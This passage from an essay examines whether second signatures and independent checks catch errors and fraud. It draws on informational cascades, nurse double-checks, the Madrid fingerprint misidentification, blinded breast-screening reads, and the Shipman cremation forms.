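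Giving the second person a different job may matter more. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a nine-country experiment with 2,506 participants in which bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people expected the monitor to expose them. But in another experiment, where participants could earn more by lying about dice rolls, pairs lied at least as much as individuals even when one member was paid separately to monitor the other.

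### What a list leaves out

Two doctors at different hospitals who shared a flat as students and play golf together every Sunday would pass all four English tests. Two who routinely approve each other's cases, as doctors in the town of Hyde did with cremation forms, would also pass. A young doctor could sign with the professor who taught her and will write her next reference, as long as he does not currently direct her work. A list of excluded relationships also can't do much about shared training, which can lead two honest strangers to make the same mistake, as it did with the programmers who overlooked the 180-degree case.

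Signing together can also create a new tie. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave participants a task on which they could cheat for money, and a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, felt closer to them, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. The effect appeared when cheating benefited both the participant and the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An approver who never asks awkward questions may therefore become popular with the people who most need checking. Rotating approvers would help, whereas checking a list of excluded relationships only at appointment would miss ties that form later.

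The usual reply is that people can verify the items on a list. *AS 1220* requires both a cooling-off period and "objectivity". An inspector can check the cooling-off period by looking up who led the last two audits, but checking the reviewer's objectivity means reading the paperwork and guessing at a state of mind. A clear rule also spares an honest junior from telling a senior colleague that their friendship is a problem. This reply seems right, but it supports a list only as a minimum, because meeting it doesn't prove that an approver is independent.

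Strict exclusion also leaves fewer competent approvers. *AS 1220* requires a reviewer to know enough to have led the audit, and a small firm may have only one or two such people. This is presumably why small firms are exempt from the cooling-off period, and why England lets two members of a clinical team sign if the third assessor comes from outside the team.

A less competent stranger can be a worse choice than a competent colleague. Suppose the colleague and an honest first signer each miss 10 per cent of bad cases, the stranger misses 30 per cent, and all these errors are independent. Suppose also that one bad case in 20 comes from a dishonest first signer. With the stranger as second approver, 4.35 per cent of bad cases get through. With the colleague, 1.45 per cent get through if the colleague never helps cover up a fraud, and 5.95 per cent if the colleague always does. The stranger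 is the better choice only if the colleague would go along with a fraud more than about 64 per cent of the time. If one bad case in five comes from a dishonest signer, the threshold is about 31 per cent.

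## Examining the case separately

A second approver with no reason to protect the first signer may still agree too readily because they know what the first signer decided. A separate examination doesn't prevent this unless it is also blind, and none of the laws described so far requires that.

### Why a second examiner may ignore what he finds

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, studied people who decide one after another. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people did, but not what those people knew. They call it an informational cascade when a person does best to copy the decision before theirs, whatever their own information suggests. They wanted to explain fads, but sign-offs given one after another work in the same way.

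Take an organisation where good and bad cases are equally common and each examiner reads a case correctly 80% of the time. The second examiner sees that the first has approved, then finds a sign that the case is bad. The approval multiplies the odds that the case is good by four, and the contrary sign, which is just as reliable, divides them by four:

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.$$

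The second examiner now faces even odds that the case is bad, the same as before anyone examined it. If he defers to his colleague whenever this happens, the pair approves everything the first examiner approves, so 20% of bad cases get through, the same as with one signer. If both examine the case without knowing the other's decision and make independent errors, only 4% get through.

Adding signatures doesn't help once examiners start copying earlier decisions. Suppose the second examiner tosses a coin when the odds are even. A third examiner who sees two approvals should put the odds at six to one that the case is good. If the third examiner's own review then suggests the case is bad, the odds fall only to 1.5 to one. The third examiner therefore approves regardless, as does everyone afterwards, so 12 per cent of bad cases get through whether three or thirty people sign.

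A second examiner should sometimes refuse a case even when he thinks it is probably good. Suppose nine in ten cases are good and the first examiner has honestly reported what he found. If the second examiner finds contrary evidence, he should still put the odds that the case is good at nine to one, which makes deferring more tempting. But he should refuse if a false approval would do more than nine times as much harm as a false refusal. Copying the first examiner is the best policy only if he cares more about how often he is right than about which mistakes he makes.

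In principle, a disciplined examiner could read the first opinion and still vote on his own findings. A blind examination removes the temptation to follow that opinion. It also deals with a problem the model leaves out, which is that an examiner who expects a sound case may not notice a contrary sign at all.

Blinding the second examiner increases false refusals. With the same 80% accuracy, a pair whose second member defers refuses 20% of good cases, while a blind pair refuses 36%. Out of 100 good and 100 bad cases, both pairs get 40 wrong: the deferring pair makes 20 errors of each kind, while the blind pair makes 4 false approvals and 36 false refusals. (The totals match at any level of accuracy, provided that both examiners are equally accurate and their errors are independent.) Blinding therefore replaces false approvals with an equal number of false refusals, which is an improvement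 only if false approvals do more harm.

Dishonesty strengthens the case for it, because a second signer who always defers lets through every bad case that the first approves on purpose.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Getting people to examine a case separately is hard even when the rules are explicit. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. At a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, the policy told nurses not to give each other any details of the drug before or during the check, in case one passed a mistake on to the other. In 2016, observers shadowed 298 nurses there while they gave 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double-check.

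The nurses checked independently 36 times, or 1% of the time. In 92.5% of cases they did check, but one nurse "primed" the other by mentioning something the other was supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug. In the other 6.5% they skipped some or all of the check. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, and the difference remained insignificant after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience, the type of patient and other factors. The rates are high because they count any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except bad timing. The checks took about 133 hours of the second nurses' time every day.

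The primed checks may still have been useful. For some drugs, the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, and they made 29 errors per 100 doses when they did and 37 when they didn't, although almost none of these checks were independent either. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so a primed check may do some good when a nurse is unsure and wants help. The observers saw only 43 independent checks in total, too few to tell whether independence would have reduced errors.

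Earlier research doesn't settle whether examining a case separately helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which reported whether they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Three of the 13 were of good quality. One of these associated double-checking with fewer errors, another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. In one children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time, though that is the step where a fresh attempt by a second person seems most useful.

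The good-quality study that found no significant association was Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). In it, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses cared for a simulated patient and faced two planted errors. All the pairs who had to double-check noticed that the vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those who had to single-check. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%, but with so few pairs this difference could be chance. Koyama points out that the two groups also handled different drugs. The double-checkers had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the policy.

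A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, ensured that the checks were independent. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with hidden errors, with either one nurse checking alone or both checking separately. They caught 66.3% of errors with a single check and 77.7% with a double check. If the two nurses' misses had been independent and each had tried as hard as when alone, the pair would have caught about 89%, so the second check provided roughly half of its theoretical benefit.

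Only experienced nurses benefited, catching 63.2% alone and 82.5% with an independent double-check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double-check, a difference that could be chance. This may be partly because they put in less effort when someone else was going to check too. Double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of drugs. Still, this is the best evidence available that separate checking works for drugs, and it supports choosing experienced checkers at least as much as it supports separating them.

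### The Madrid fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries for help. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer called Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed with both.

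In April the Spanish police compared Mayfield's prints and reported a negative result. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue that they were wrong, then arrested Mayfield on 6 May. An independent expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. But the Spanish police had meanwhile traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent two weeks in custody.

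The FBI brought in a panel of outside experts to review the mistake, according to a 2006 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Some of them called the verification "tainted" because the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. He also knew whose conclusion it was, since FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers. According to the office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), these arrangements contributed to a culture in which "[t]o disagree was not an expected response".

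The Office of the Inspector General nevertheless found too little evidence that the verification procedure had helped to cause the error, partly because three experienced FBI examiners and the court's expert had all identified Mayfield. That reasoning is weak, because everyone after the first examiner was reviewing an identification that somebody else had already made. Their agreement is what we would expect in a cascade, but also what we would expect if the two men's prints were so alike that anybody would have confused them. Such a likeness is quite possible, because a computer that searches millions of prints for the closest match will sometimes find a remarkably similar one. We cannot tell from four opinions given in sequence which explanation is right, though a few blind examinations might have shown us.

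The first examiner's work had a similar flaw. The inspectors blamed circular reasoning, in which he looked at Mayfield's print and then reinterpreted unclear marks in the Madrid print to fit it. The examiners counted 15 points of agreement, more than the 12 at which the FBI then waived the requirement for a supervisor's written approval. Such a count adds little evidence of a match if the examiner has used one print to decide what is in the other.

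*Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners made six false matches in total, and a blind second examiner would have caught all six. This is encouraging, but six errors are too few to show how well second examiners would do with a print as misleading as the one from Madrid.

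False exclusions, where an examiner wrongly decides that two prints came from different people, were much more common, at 7.5%. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a follow-up by the same research group the next year, estimated that a blind second examiner would contradict 81% of these errors and repeat 19%. The participants' overall rate of false exclusions was 8.8%, so examiners were about twice as likely as usual to make this mistake on prints that another examiner had wrongly excluded. This is the effect of shared difficulty that the formula for joint failures predicts, though much weaker than in the formula's worst examples. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated 30% of their own false exclusions, so a different examiner was a better check than having the same one look again.

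Palm prints show a similar pattern. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test in which 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7% and a false-exclusion rate of 9.5%. Examiners evidently try harder to avoid false matches. A two-key rule for matches adds to this imbalance, since the second examiner can block a match but never sees an exclusion.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) found only one study of verification in firearms examination, where examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. In that study of European casework, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind, and the effect was stronger when the first examiner was the more senior of the two. The paper calls non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two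 people reached the same conclusion independently.

That goes a little too far. In casework the correct answer isn't known, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiners. A verifier who knows the first conclusion also still catches some errors. But the complaint about false impressions is fair. One examiner who made a false match in a proficiency test noted that a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded".

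### Keeping the first answer secret

If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner knows that the first found a match. Every two-key sign-off has this problem, because a refusal by the first signer ends the matter. When a case reaches the second signer, they know that the first approved it, even if nobody tells them.

An FBI review team proposed that each report include a blind verification with a decoy print, and that up to a tenth of the verification packages contain difficult pairs that did not match. Staff tried to make realistic decoys but found it slow and difficult. Instead, in cases that depended on a single print, which the FBI considered the riskiest, it began sending some genuine exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification along with the matches. A single match now had to pass both an ordinary verification and a blind one.

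The laboratory also took precautions against smaller clues. It chose blind verifiers from another team, who were less likely to have overheard anything about the case, and gave them one unmarked photograph instead of a screen image that would reveal a computer match. The examiners the inspectors interviewed for the 2011 follow-up said they could not guess the original conclusion.

Copying this would mean sending the second approver some cases that the first signer has refused. This seems manageable for documents or images, though it takes extra time. It would be hard to justify for a psychiatric patient, who would have to undergo another examination after a doctor had already decided against detention.

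### When blinding helps in breast screening

In breast screening in many European countries, two readers look at each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared results for 1.1 million women in England according to whether the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. It did so for about a third of the women.

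Seeing the first reader's opinion influenced second readers only when that opinion was to recall. Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when they could see the first opinion and 69.8% when they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing, the second chose recall 2.3% of the time either way. Perhaps a recall draws the second reader's attention to a suspicious spot, while a normal reading gives them nothing in particular to look at. The influence was also modest, since even second readers who could see the first opinion disagreed with about a quarter of these recalls, far from the total deference in the cascade example.

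In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements. In the Dutch programme that Klompenhouwer and colleagues studied in 2015, either reader could have a woman recalled. The table gives both sets of results as Cooper and colleagues report them.

| | England, first opinion visible | England, first opinion hidden | Netherlands, first opinion visible | Netherlands, first opinion hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
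| Women recalled | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 82.6% | 82.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |

Under the Dutch rule, both readers must agree before a woman is sent home, so the rule is a two-key sign-off for that decision. This makes a missed cancer a false approval and an unnecessary recall a false refusal. Blinding cut the share of missed cancers from 24.5% to 16.9% and increased unnecessary recalls, as the cascade model predicts. For every 1,000 women, about 0.6 fewer developed a cancer between screenings and 4 more had an unnecessary recall. Biopsies that found no cancer also became more common. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against several frightening weeks for healthy women. The evidence is also less clear than the percentages suggest, since the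 number of cancers found at screening did not differ significantly.

In England, blinding reduced unnecessary recalls and had no clear effect on the share of cancers caught. The difference probably comes from the third reader. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, two blind examiners disagree about 32% of cases. If a third examiner with the same accuracy settles these, the rates of false approvals and false refusals are both 10.4%, compared with 20% for one examiner alone. But the third examiner can only help with cases on which the first two disagree. If the second reader copies an unnecessary recall, the case never reaches the third.

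Some of the English benefit may not come from blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.1% against 5.3%), even though they had no earlier opinion to influence them. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers. Results were similar within six centres that used both methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody assigned the readers at random. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for programmes with a third reader. European guidelines used to recommend blinding too, but the most recent version Cooper and colleagues cite takes no position outside research.

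There is also a case for letting some second readers see the first opinion. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations from a Scottish service where the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers, and they left less work for the third reader. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn by starting as unblinded second readers.

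This is sensible as training, but it doesn't make the novice a useful check. If the first reader is right 90% of the time and the novice 70%, a novice who disagrees is probably wrong, so deferring does little damage. But deferring also means the expert is effectively working alone. The absence of measured harm is weak evidence in any case, because the service had only 11 readers and did not record who had looked at the first opinion.

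### Faults that leave no trace

A blind examination helps little if the examiner can't see the fault. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Anyone who compares the two can spot the wrong bag. But if the doctor prescribed too much for the patient's weight, the label will match the prescription and both will be wrong. Pfeiffer classes finding such an error as critical thinking, not checking, and gives the dose errors in Douglass's trial as an example. This may be why every double-checking pair in that trial noticed the wrong vial, while two thirds of them missed the wrong dose.

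People also miss visible faults if nothing tells them where to look. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2010 simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for mistakes. They detected wrong-patient errors 15% of the time with an ordinary checklist and 80% of the time when the list told them to verify the patient's identity. A rule that only requires a "separate examination" doesn't ensure that the second approver examines the right thing.

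Some faults leave no visible trace. The doctors who looked at the bodies of patients murdered by Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in Hyde, could not see that he had injected them with an opiate. Signs can also fade between examinations. A psychiatric patient who was violent on Monday may be calm on Thursday, which is presumably one reason English law limits the gap between the two doctors' visits.

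Blinding can make this worse by withholding information the second approver needs. For example, the first doctor may know that a patient threatened his wife last night. A second doctor who meets a polite man and has not heard about the threat may well refuse to detain him. Mammogram readers likewise find an image harder to judge without earlier ones for comparison.

Separating facts from conclusions helps, because the second doctor can then hear about the threat without hearing that a colleague has recommended detention. The Victorian lunacy certificate had separate headings for observed and reported facts, so an official could easily have passed on the facts and held back the opinion. But the first signer can still choose which facts to pass on. If he invented the threat, the second doctor will believe it, and examining the patient separately may not expose the lie.

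### Recording a view before seeing the other's

A practical compromise is for the second approver to examine the case, write down a conclusion and the reasons for it, and only then read the first signer's. The second approver can still change their mind, but the original entry stays on file. This preserves most of the benefit of a blind examination and lets the two compare what they know. Unlike full blinding, it still works, though less well, when the second approver already suspects what the first signer decided.

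The FBI adopted a version of this for the work of a single examiner. Examiners must now mark up the crime scene print before they look at any suspect's. If the suspect's print then leads them to notice something new, they must record it on a second photograph, so that the first still shows what they saw unaided. Training materials warn them to treat such late discoveries with caution. The inspectors thought better records might have helped the examiners in the Mayfield case notice how many differences they were explaining away.

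The rule that second readers reach their own opinion before seeing the first has to be enforced. The Scottish screening software lets them see the first opinion before they commit to their own, and keeps no usable record of whether they looked. Hiding the first opinion until the second reader has saved their own would cost almost nothing extra. It would also produce data that organisations usually lack about their approvers: how often the two disagree before they confer, who gives way, and, where the truth later comes out, which of them was right.

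How the rule handles an initial refusal matters just as much. In Schikora's bribery experiment, the officials also chose privately before seeing each other's choice, but the reluctant ones then gave way more often than not. An approver who records a refusal and then switches to approval should therefore have to write down the specific fact that changed their mind, and a colleague's confidence should not count.

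## Questioning people other than the first signer

A second approver who relies on the first signer for the facts can be deceived if that signer lies, even after a separate visit or a blind examination. To guard against this, the approver needs to question somebody else who knows what happened. Form C, the second of two medical certificates that doctors in England and Wales completed before most cremations, had space to record such questioning. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester, got fellow GPs to sign Form C for many patients he had murdered, and they hardly ever questioned anyone but him. The Shipman Inquiry, chaired by the judge Dame Janet Smith, concluded that he killed about 215 patients over 24 years.

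### A form designed to catch a doctor who kills

Cremation destroys evidence that an exhumation might recover. The committee that drafted the first cremation regulations, in 1903, took seriously the possibility that the doctor certifying a death was the murderer. It had a model in the Cremation Society, a private body that already required certificates from two doctors and had a third, the medical referee, check the papers. The committee thought the second certificate had failed. The second doctor was supposed to investigate separately, but in practice usually did little except vouch for the first doctor's honesty.

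Ideally the referee would have investigated every death in person, but the distances were too great. A referee who only read papers would pass a murderer's certificate, because the murderer would make it convincing. So the committee kept the second doctor and required a personal inquiry by somebody with standing of their own, such as a police surgeon, a medical officer of health, a consultant at a large hospital or a doctor the crematorium's owners had nominated.

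By 1930 cremations had risen from 477 a year to 4,533, and eligible doctors were scarce and reportedly charged too much. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, suggested that each crematorium appoint a panel of doctors. The crematoria objected, and the ministry accepted their alternative, which allowed any doctor of five years' standing to sign Form C, except a relative of the deceased or a relative or business partner of the doctor who had signed the first certificate, Form B.

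The new Form C had eight questions. The first three were whether the doctor had seen the body, carefully examined its exterior and performed a post-mortem. The fourth was whether the doctor had seen and questioned the Form B doctor. Questions 5 to 8 were whether the doctor had seen and questioned another doctor who had attended the patient, anyone who had nursed the patient or been present at the death, a relative, or any other person. For these four, the doctor had to give names and addresses and say whether they had seen each person alone.

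No regulation required a yes to any of the questions. In 1935 medical referees reported that some doctors invariably answered no to questions 5 to 8, and that a few signed without discussing the death with the Form B doctor. The Home Secretary wrote to all referees that they should generally insist on a yes to questions 1, 2 and 4, but he didn't mention the rest. A second doctor could therefore satisfy him by looking at the body and listening to the Form B doctor, whom the second doctor's form was meant to check.

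People argued about Form C for the next forty years without changing it much. The organisations that ran crematoria wanted to abolish it, partly because it had never led to the detection of a crime in almost half a century. This could have been because the form deterred criminals or because nobody was looking for crimes. The British Medical Association (BMA) favoured the first explanation, and its representative, John Havard, argued around 1960 that criminals knew an independent doctor would question relatives and nurses in every case. The medical referees, who read the completed forms every day, knew that this questioning did not always happen. Pathologists told the same Home Office working party that questions 5 and 6 were essential to any check on the first doctor, but that the second doctor was often a friend who "was naturally reluctant to act inquisitorially".

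In 1971 a government committee under Norman Brodrick recommended scrapping Form C as worthless. It thought people had exaggerated the risk of secret homicide. But it had studied only deaths already known to the police or a coroner (the official who investigates unexplained deaths), so its evidence would have missed any murder that everyone took for a natural death. The government left Form C unchanged.

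### How the doctors in Hyde signed

Between 1980 and 1998, eleven doctors in Hyde signed 283 of these forms for Shipman. He had killed 160 of the patients. Six of the doctors later faced charges of serious professional misconduct, and The Independent reported that those six had signed 214 forms, 124 of them for patients he had killed. Smith's figures for each doctor also add up to 214 forms, but to 125 killings. (A contemporary report that dated these forms from 1980 to 1988 must contain a misprint, since most of them are from the 1990s.)

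All eleven doctors met the legal test of independence, since none was Shipman's relative or partner. But he chose who signed. He had a standing arrangement with two practices at nearby Clarendon House and then, from 1993, with the Brooke Practice, which doctors from one of those two had just set up. Its five doctors took turns signing his forms under an informal rota, and three of them asked him to sign theirs in return. Doctors received a fee for each signature, which was £45.50 by the time of the Inquiry. Most of the doctors who gave evidence had never considered why the law required the second doctor to be independent, and treated the rule as a technicality.

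They also saw the bodies. Some examined them carefully and others barely looked, but the difference didn't matter because an injected opiate leaves at most a small puncture. Shipman was ready to explain these marks, and after killing Vera Whittingslow in 1997, he gave her family an innocent reason for hers before anyone could ask.

The second doctors then questioned Shipman, as the form required. He would usually call at the second doctor's surgery and give a long, fluent account of the patient's history and last hours. He often left the written Form B at the funeral director's, so the second doctor saw it only after deciding that his account made sense. Even doctors who had the form in front of them tended to rely on what he had told them. As a result, they missed some strange entries. According to one form, a woman had died of bronchopneumonia, alone in her chair, about an hour and a quarter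 after Shipman left her. On two others, he gave the cause of death as "natural causes", which doesn't identify a cause.

In all but three cases, these doctors questioned nobody else. In those three, they spoke to nurses or carers, and Smith thought the doctors might have met them by chance while doing something else.

Smith did not blame the Hyde doctors for this general approach. Doctors all over the country signed in the same way, nobody had trained them to do otherwise, and the Home Office had known about it for decades. But she criticised the six for particular forms they should have refused to sign, or for patterns they should have noticed. The General Medical Council, which disciplines doctors, cleared them all. The panel that cleared four of them said Shipman's spoken account would have been impossible to tell from an honest one. If that is right, telling doctors to listen more critically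 would have achieved little, and they needed a source of information other than Shipman.

### Mrs Middleton's granddaughter

Shipman killed Deborah Middleton in January 1986. He wrote on Form B that her granddaughter had been present at the death, and he gave several contradictory times. Norman Beenstock, who had been in general practice for about 25 years, signed as the second doctor. He later said that he must have noticed the times and assumed Shipman had made a mistake. He had noted the granddaughter's presence and had the impression that the death was expected.

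The granddaughter had not been there, and the death had greatly surprised her. Beenstock could have learned both facts from one conversation with her. The granddaughter could not correct the form herself, because doctors and crematoria treated Form B as confidential and never showed it to relatives. This let Shipman tell the family one story and his colleagues another, as he often did.

Smith pointed out that a duty to question the granddaughter could have helped even if Beenstock had never caught Shipman in a lie. If Shipman had expected Beenstock to call her, he could not have safely named her as a witness. He might then have written that Mrs Middleton had died alone, which would have made Beenstock more likely to suggest reporting the death to the coroner. The coroner could have ordered a post-mortem, and toxicology tests might have found the drug.

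Beenstock had tried questioning other people early in his career and found it "unrewarding in every way". This is plausible, because most first signers are honest and most of these conversations only confirm what they wrote. If one form in a thousand concealed a murder, a doctor who signed two forms a month would see one about every 42 years on average. A check on rare fraud will feel pointless to nearly everyone who carries it out, so it probably cannot depend on their finding it worthwhile.

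Shipman's other forms listed many similar witnesses. He wrote that the warden of a sheltered housing complex was present when Maureen Ward died of cancer, but he had actually gone to tell the warden that he had found Miss Ward dead. The warden had seen her out earlier that day, apparently well. The sister-in-law he placed at Elizabeth Fletcher's death did not exist. The deputy manager of a care home really was present when Eileen Crompton died, and could have reported that Shipman had first given Mrs Crompton an injection that he said would "kill or cure" her.

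Some witnesses would have supported Shipman's account. Two patients died in his surgery while his practice nurse was there, and she sincerely believed that at least the first death was natural. Some families trusted him so completely that they would only have repeated his explanation. Smith claimed only that a duty to question someone would have deterred Shipman from some of the killings or led to his being caught sooner.

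Because he killed so many people, even a weak check would have had many chances to work. Susan Booth, one of the Brooke Practice doctors, signed forms for 29 patients whom he had killed. If questioning a witness had produced a contradiction in just one case in ten, and the cases were independent, her chance of finding at least one contradiction would have been

$$1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 95\%.$$

A contradiction would not have made her suspect murder immediately. She would probably have asked Shipman about it, and he would have had an answer.

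In 1988 Peter Bennett, another of the second doctors, told Shipman that he couldn't sign for Walter Tingle because such a sudden death should go to the coroner. Shipman, who had killed Mr Tingle, replied that he had already spoken to the coroner, who was content for him to certify the death. Bennett regarded the coroner's acceptance as "the gold standard", so he signed. Nobody knows whether Shipman spoke to the coroner, because the coroner's office kept no record of such calls. Bennett had good reason to trust the coroner, but he had heard the coroner's opinion only from Shipman.

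### A note in the margin

In July 2002 Derek North, a general practitioner in Hampshire, looked at the Hyde forms on the Inquiry's website and was amazed that the second doctors had answered no to all of questions 5 to 8. His local crematorium's form had a note requiring at least one of those answers to be yes. The Inquiry then found similar notes at several other crematoria. Darlington's dated from about 1970, Warrington's dated from the 1990s, and some were older than anyone could remember. The Home Office officials responsible did not know about the notes.

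Where the form had the note, doctors followed it in all but a few cases, and those few may have involved doctors from neighbouring areas who were used to a different form. On forms without the note, most doctors answered no to all four questions. The regulations were the same throughout England and Wales, so the note seems to have made a large difference.

Crematoria that adopted the rule might have had unusually careful local doctors to begin with. But the Warrington referee introduced it because he was dissatisfied with forms that reported only a conversation between the two doctors. That suggests the note changed what doctors did there. Firm wording also mattered. One group of crematoria asked for an enquiry "wherever possible", and their referee said that general practitioners usually provided one but hospital doctors never did.

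Doctors who had questioned bereaved relatives found little sign of the distress that many doctors elsewhere expected, provided that somebody had told the family to expect a call and explained why. Many saw the conversation as a good chance for relatives to mention doubts. Few relatives would go to the police about a death that puzzled them, but they might well tell a doctor who asked.

Requiring questions in every case also makes them less insulting to the first signer. Ian Morgan, a medical referee, told the Inquiry that asking to see another general practitioner's records would imply suspicion. At the hospice where he was medical director, staff left the records out for every second doctor, so reading them did not imply suspicion of anyone.

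There are no figures for how many errors or crimes the extra questions uncovered. A doctor could comply by speaking briefly to a nurse, and one who wanted to avoid trouble could choose the least informative witness. Still, voluntary questioning was no substitute for a requirement. Even after the Hyde doctors learned that Shipman had used them to conceal murders, none of them told the Inquiry that they had started speaking to relatives.

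### What Linda Reynolds noticed

Linda Reynolds joined the Brooke Practice in September 1996 after 19 years at a practice in Stockport. She soon noticed that she was signing Form C more often than before, and that Shipman had been present at several of the deaths, which is unusual for a general practitioner. When she mentioned this to her partners in late 1997, they said that he had many elderly patients and liked to visit them unannounced, which somewhat reassured her.

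She signed 11 forms for Shipman. He had killed all 11 patients, yet Smith found no obvious inaccuracy, inconsistency or medical implausibility in any of the forms. Shipman's forms were abnormal taken together, but the rota had divided them between five doctors. In 1997 the practice signed 40 forms for him, but no doctor signed more than ten. Different doctors also received forms with different oddities, as the table shows. The table's totals include forms that some of them signed before the Brooke Practice existed.

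| Doctor | Forms signed for Shipman | Patients he had killed | Forms in 1997 | What kept recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth | 41 | 29 | 8 | Shipman was present at the death |
| Dirckze | 44 | 25 | 10 | The patient died soon after his visit |
| MacGillivray | 44 | 25 | 9 | The patient died alone |
| Patel | 29 | 22 | 7 | Either Shipman was present or nobody was |
| Reynolds | 11 | 11 | 6 | Either Shipman was present or nobody was |

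Alastair MacGillivray could have found from his own files that Shipman's patients died alone far more often than his did. Of the 63 patients for whom he signed Form B between 1986 and 1998, all but four died with a relative, friend or carer present. Of the 44 Shipman patients for whom he signed Form C, 23 died alone. But he considered one death at a time, as the form required. The Brooke doctors also rarely signed for anyone but Shipman, so they had little to compare his cases with, although Reynolds could compare them with cases in Stockport.

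The decisive information came from outside the medical profession. In February 1998 a local funeral director, Deborah Bambroffe, told Booth she was worried about how many of Shipman's patients were dying. Many were elderly women found sitting in a chair, fully dressed and with no sign of illness. On 24 March Reynolds reported the practice's concerns to the coroner. The police investigation that followed, the subject of a separate Shipman Inquiry report, ended on 17 April without detecting anything. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

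Having one person see all the forms doesn't help if that person isn't looking for patterns. The two medical referees at the local crematorium authorised the cremation of 207 of Shipman's patients, 130 of whom he had killed. One of them, Betty Hinchliffe, handled about 2,000 cremations a year from all doctors. Both referees treated the job as clerical, checking that the forms were complete and agreed with each other. Neither ever refused a cremation or ordered a post-mortem.

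### Medical examiners

Under the cremation form that replaced Form C in 2009, the second doctor was expected to speak to someone besides the first. Parliament suspended the form in 2020, early in the pandemic, and never reinstated it. Since 9 September 2024, England and Wales have relied on medical examiners, who must scrutinise every death that a coroner does not investigate, whether the family chooses burial or cremation.

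A medical examiner is a doctor of at least five years' standing, usually a consultant or experienced general practitioner, who does this work part-time. Examiners may not scrutinise a death if they treated the patient or have close ties to the patient or the certifying doctor. In England, most examiners work from offices in hospital trusts, so an examiner and a certifying doctor may well share an employer. To limit the employer's influence, the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* gives it no say over an examiner's professional judgement, and examiners answer professionally to a National Medical Examiner.

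The doctor who attended the patient proposes a cause of death. The examiner, or a trained officer working under the examiner, reviews the medical records, speaks to the doctor if necessary, and offers to discuss the cause of death and the care with the family. An examiner who isn't satisfied can ask the doctor to reconsider or refer the death to the coroner. The examiner must approve the certificate before the family can use it to register the death.

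Medical records can reveal a missed diagnosis or an implausible cause of death, but the first signer may have written them. Shipman wrote in one victim's notes that he had called an ambulance, evidently to support his story. Relatives know less about medicine, but he could not change what they remembered. An examiner who contacts every family makes routine what question 7 of Form C left optional. However, relatives may decline to talk, and some may not have seen the patient for months.

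The available figures are better evidence about accuracy than about crime. When the Office for National Statistics studied early pilots of the scheme, scrutiny had changed the recorded underlying cause of death in about a fifth of cases. That is a large effect for a second signature, and most of it probably reflects ordinary mistakes in filling in certificates. In 2024, which included the first months of the statutory system, deaths reported to coroners in England and Wales fell by about a tenth, to roughly 175,000. Examiners probably contributed by settling cases that doctors would once have referred out of caution, but the number was already falling. The lower total also doesn't show whether the right deaths reach the coroner. The extra scrutiny causes a modest delay, since ministers have said the typical time from death to registration rose from about seven days to eight.

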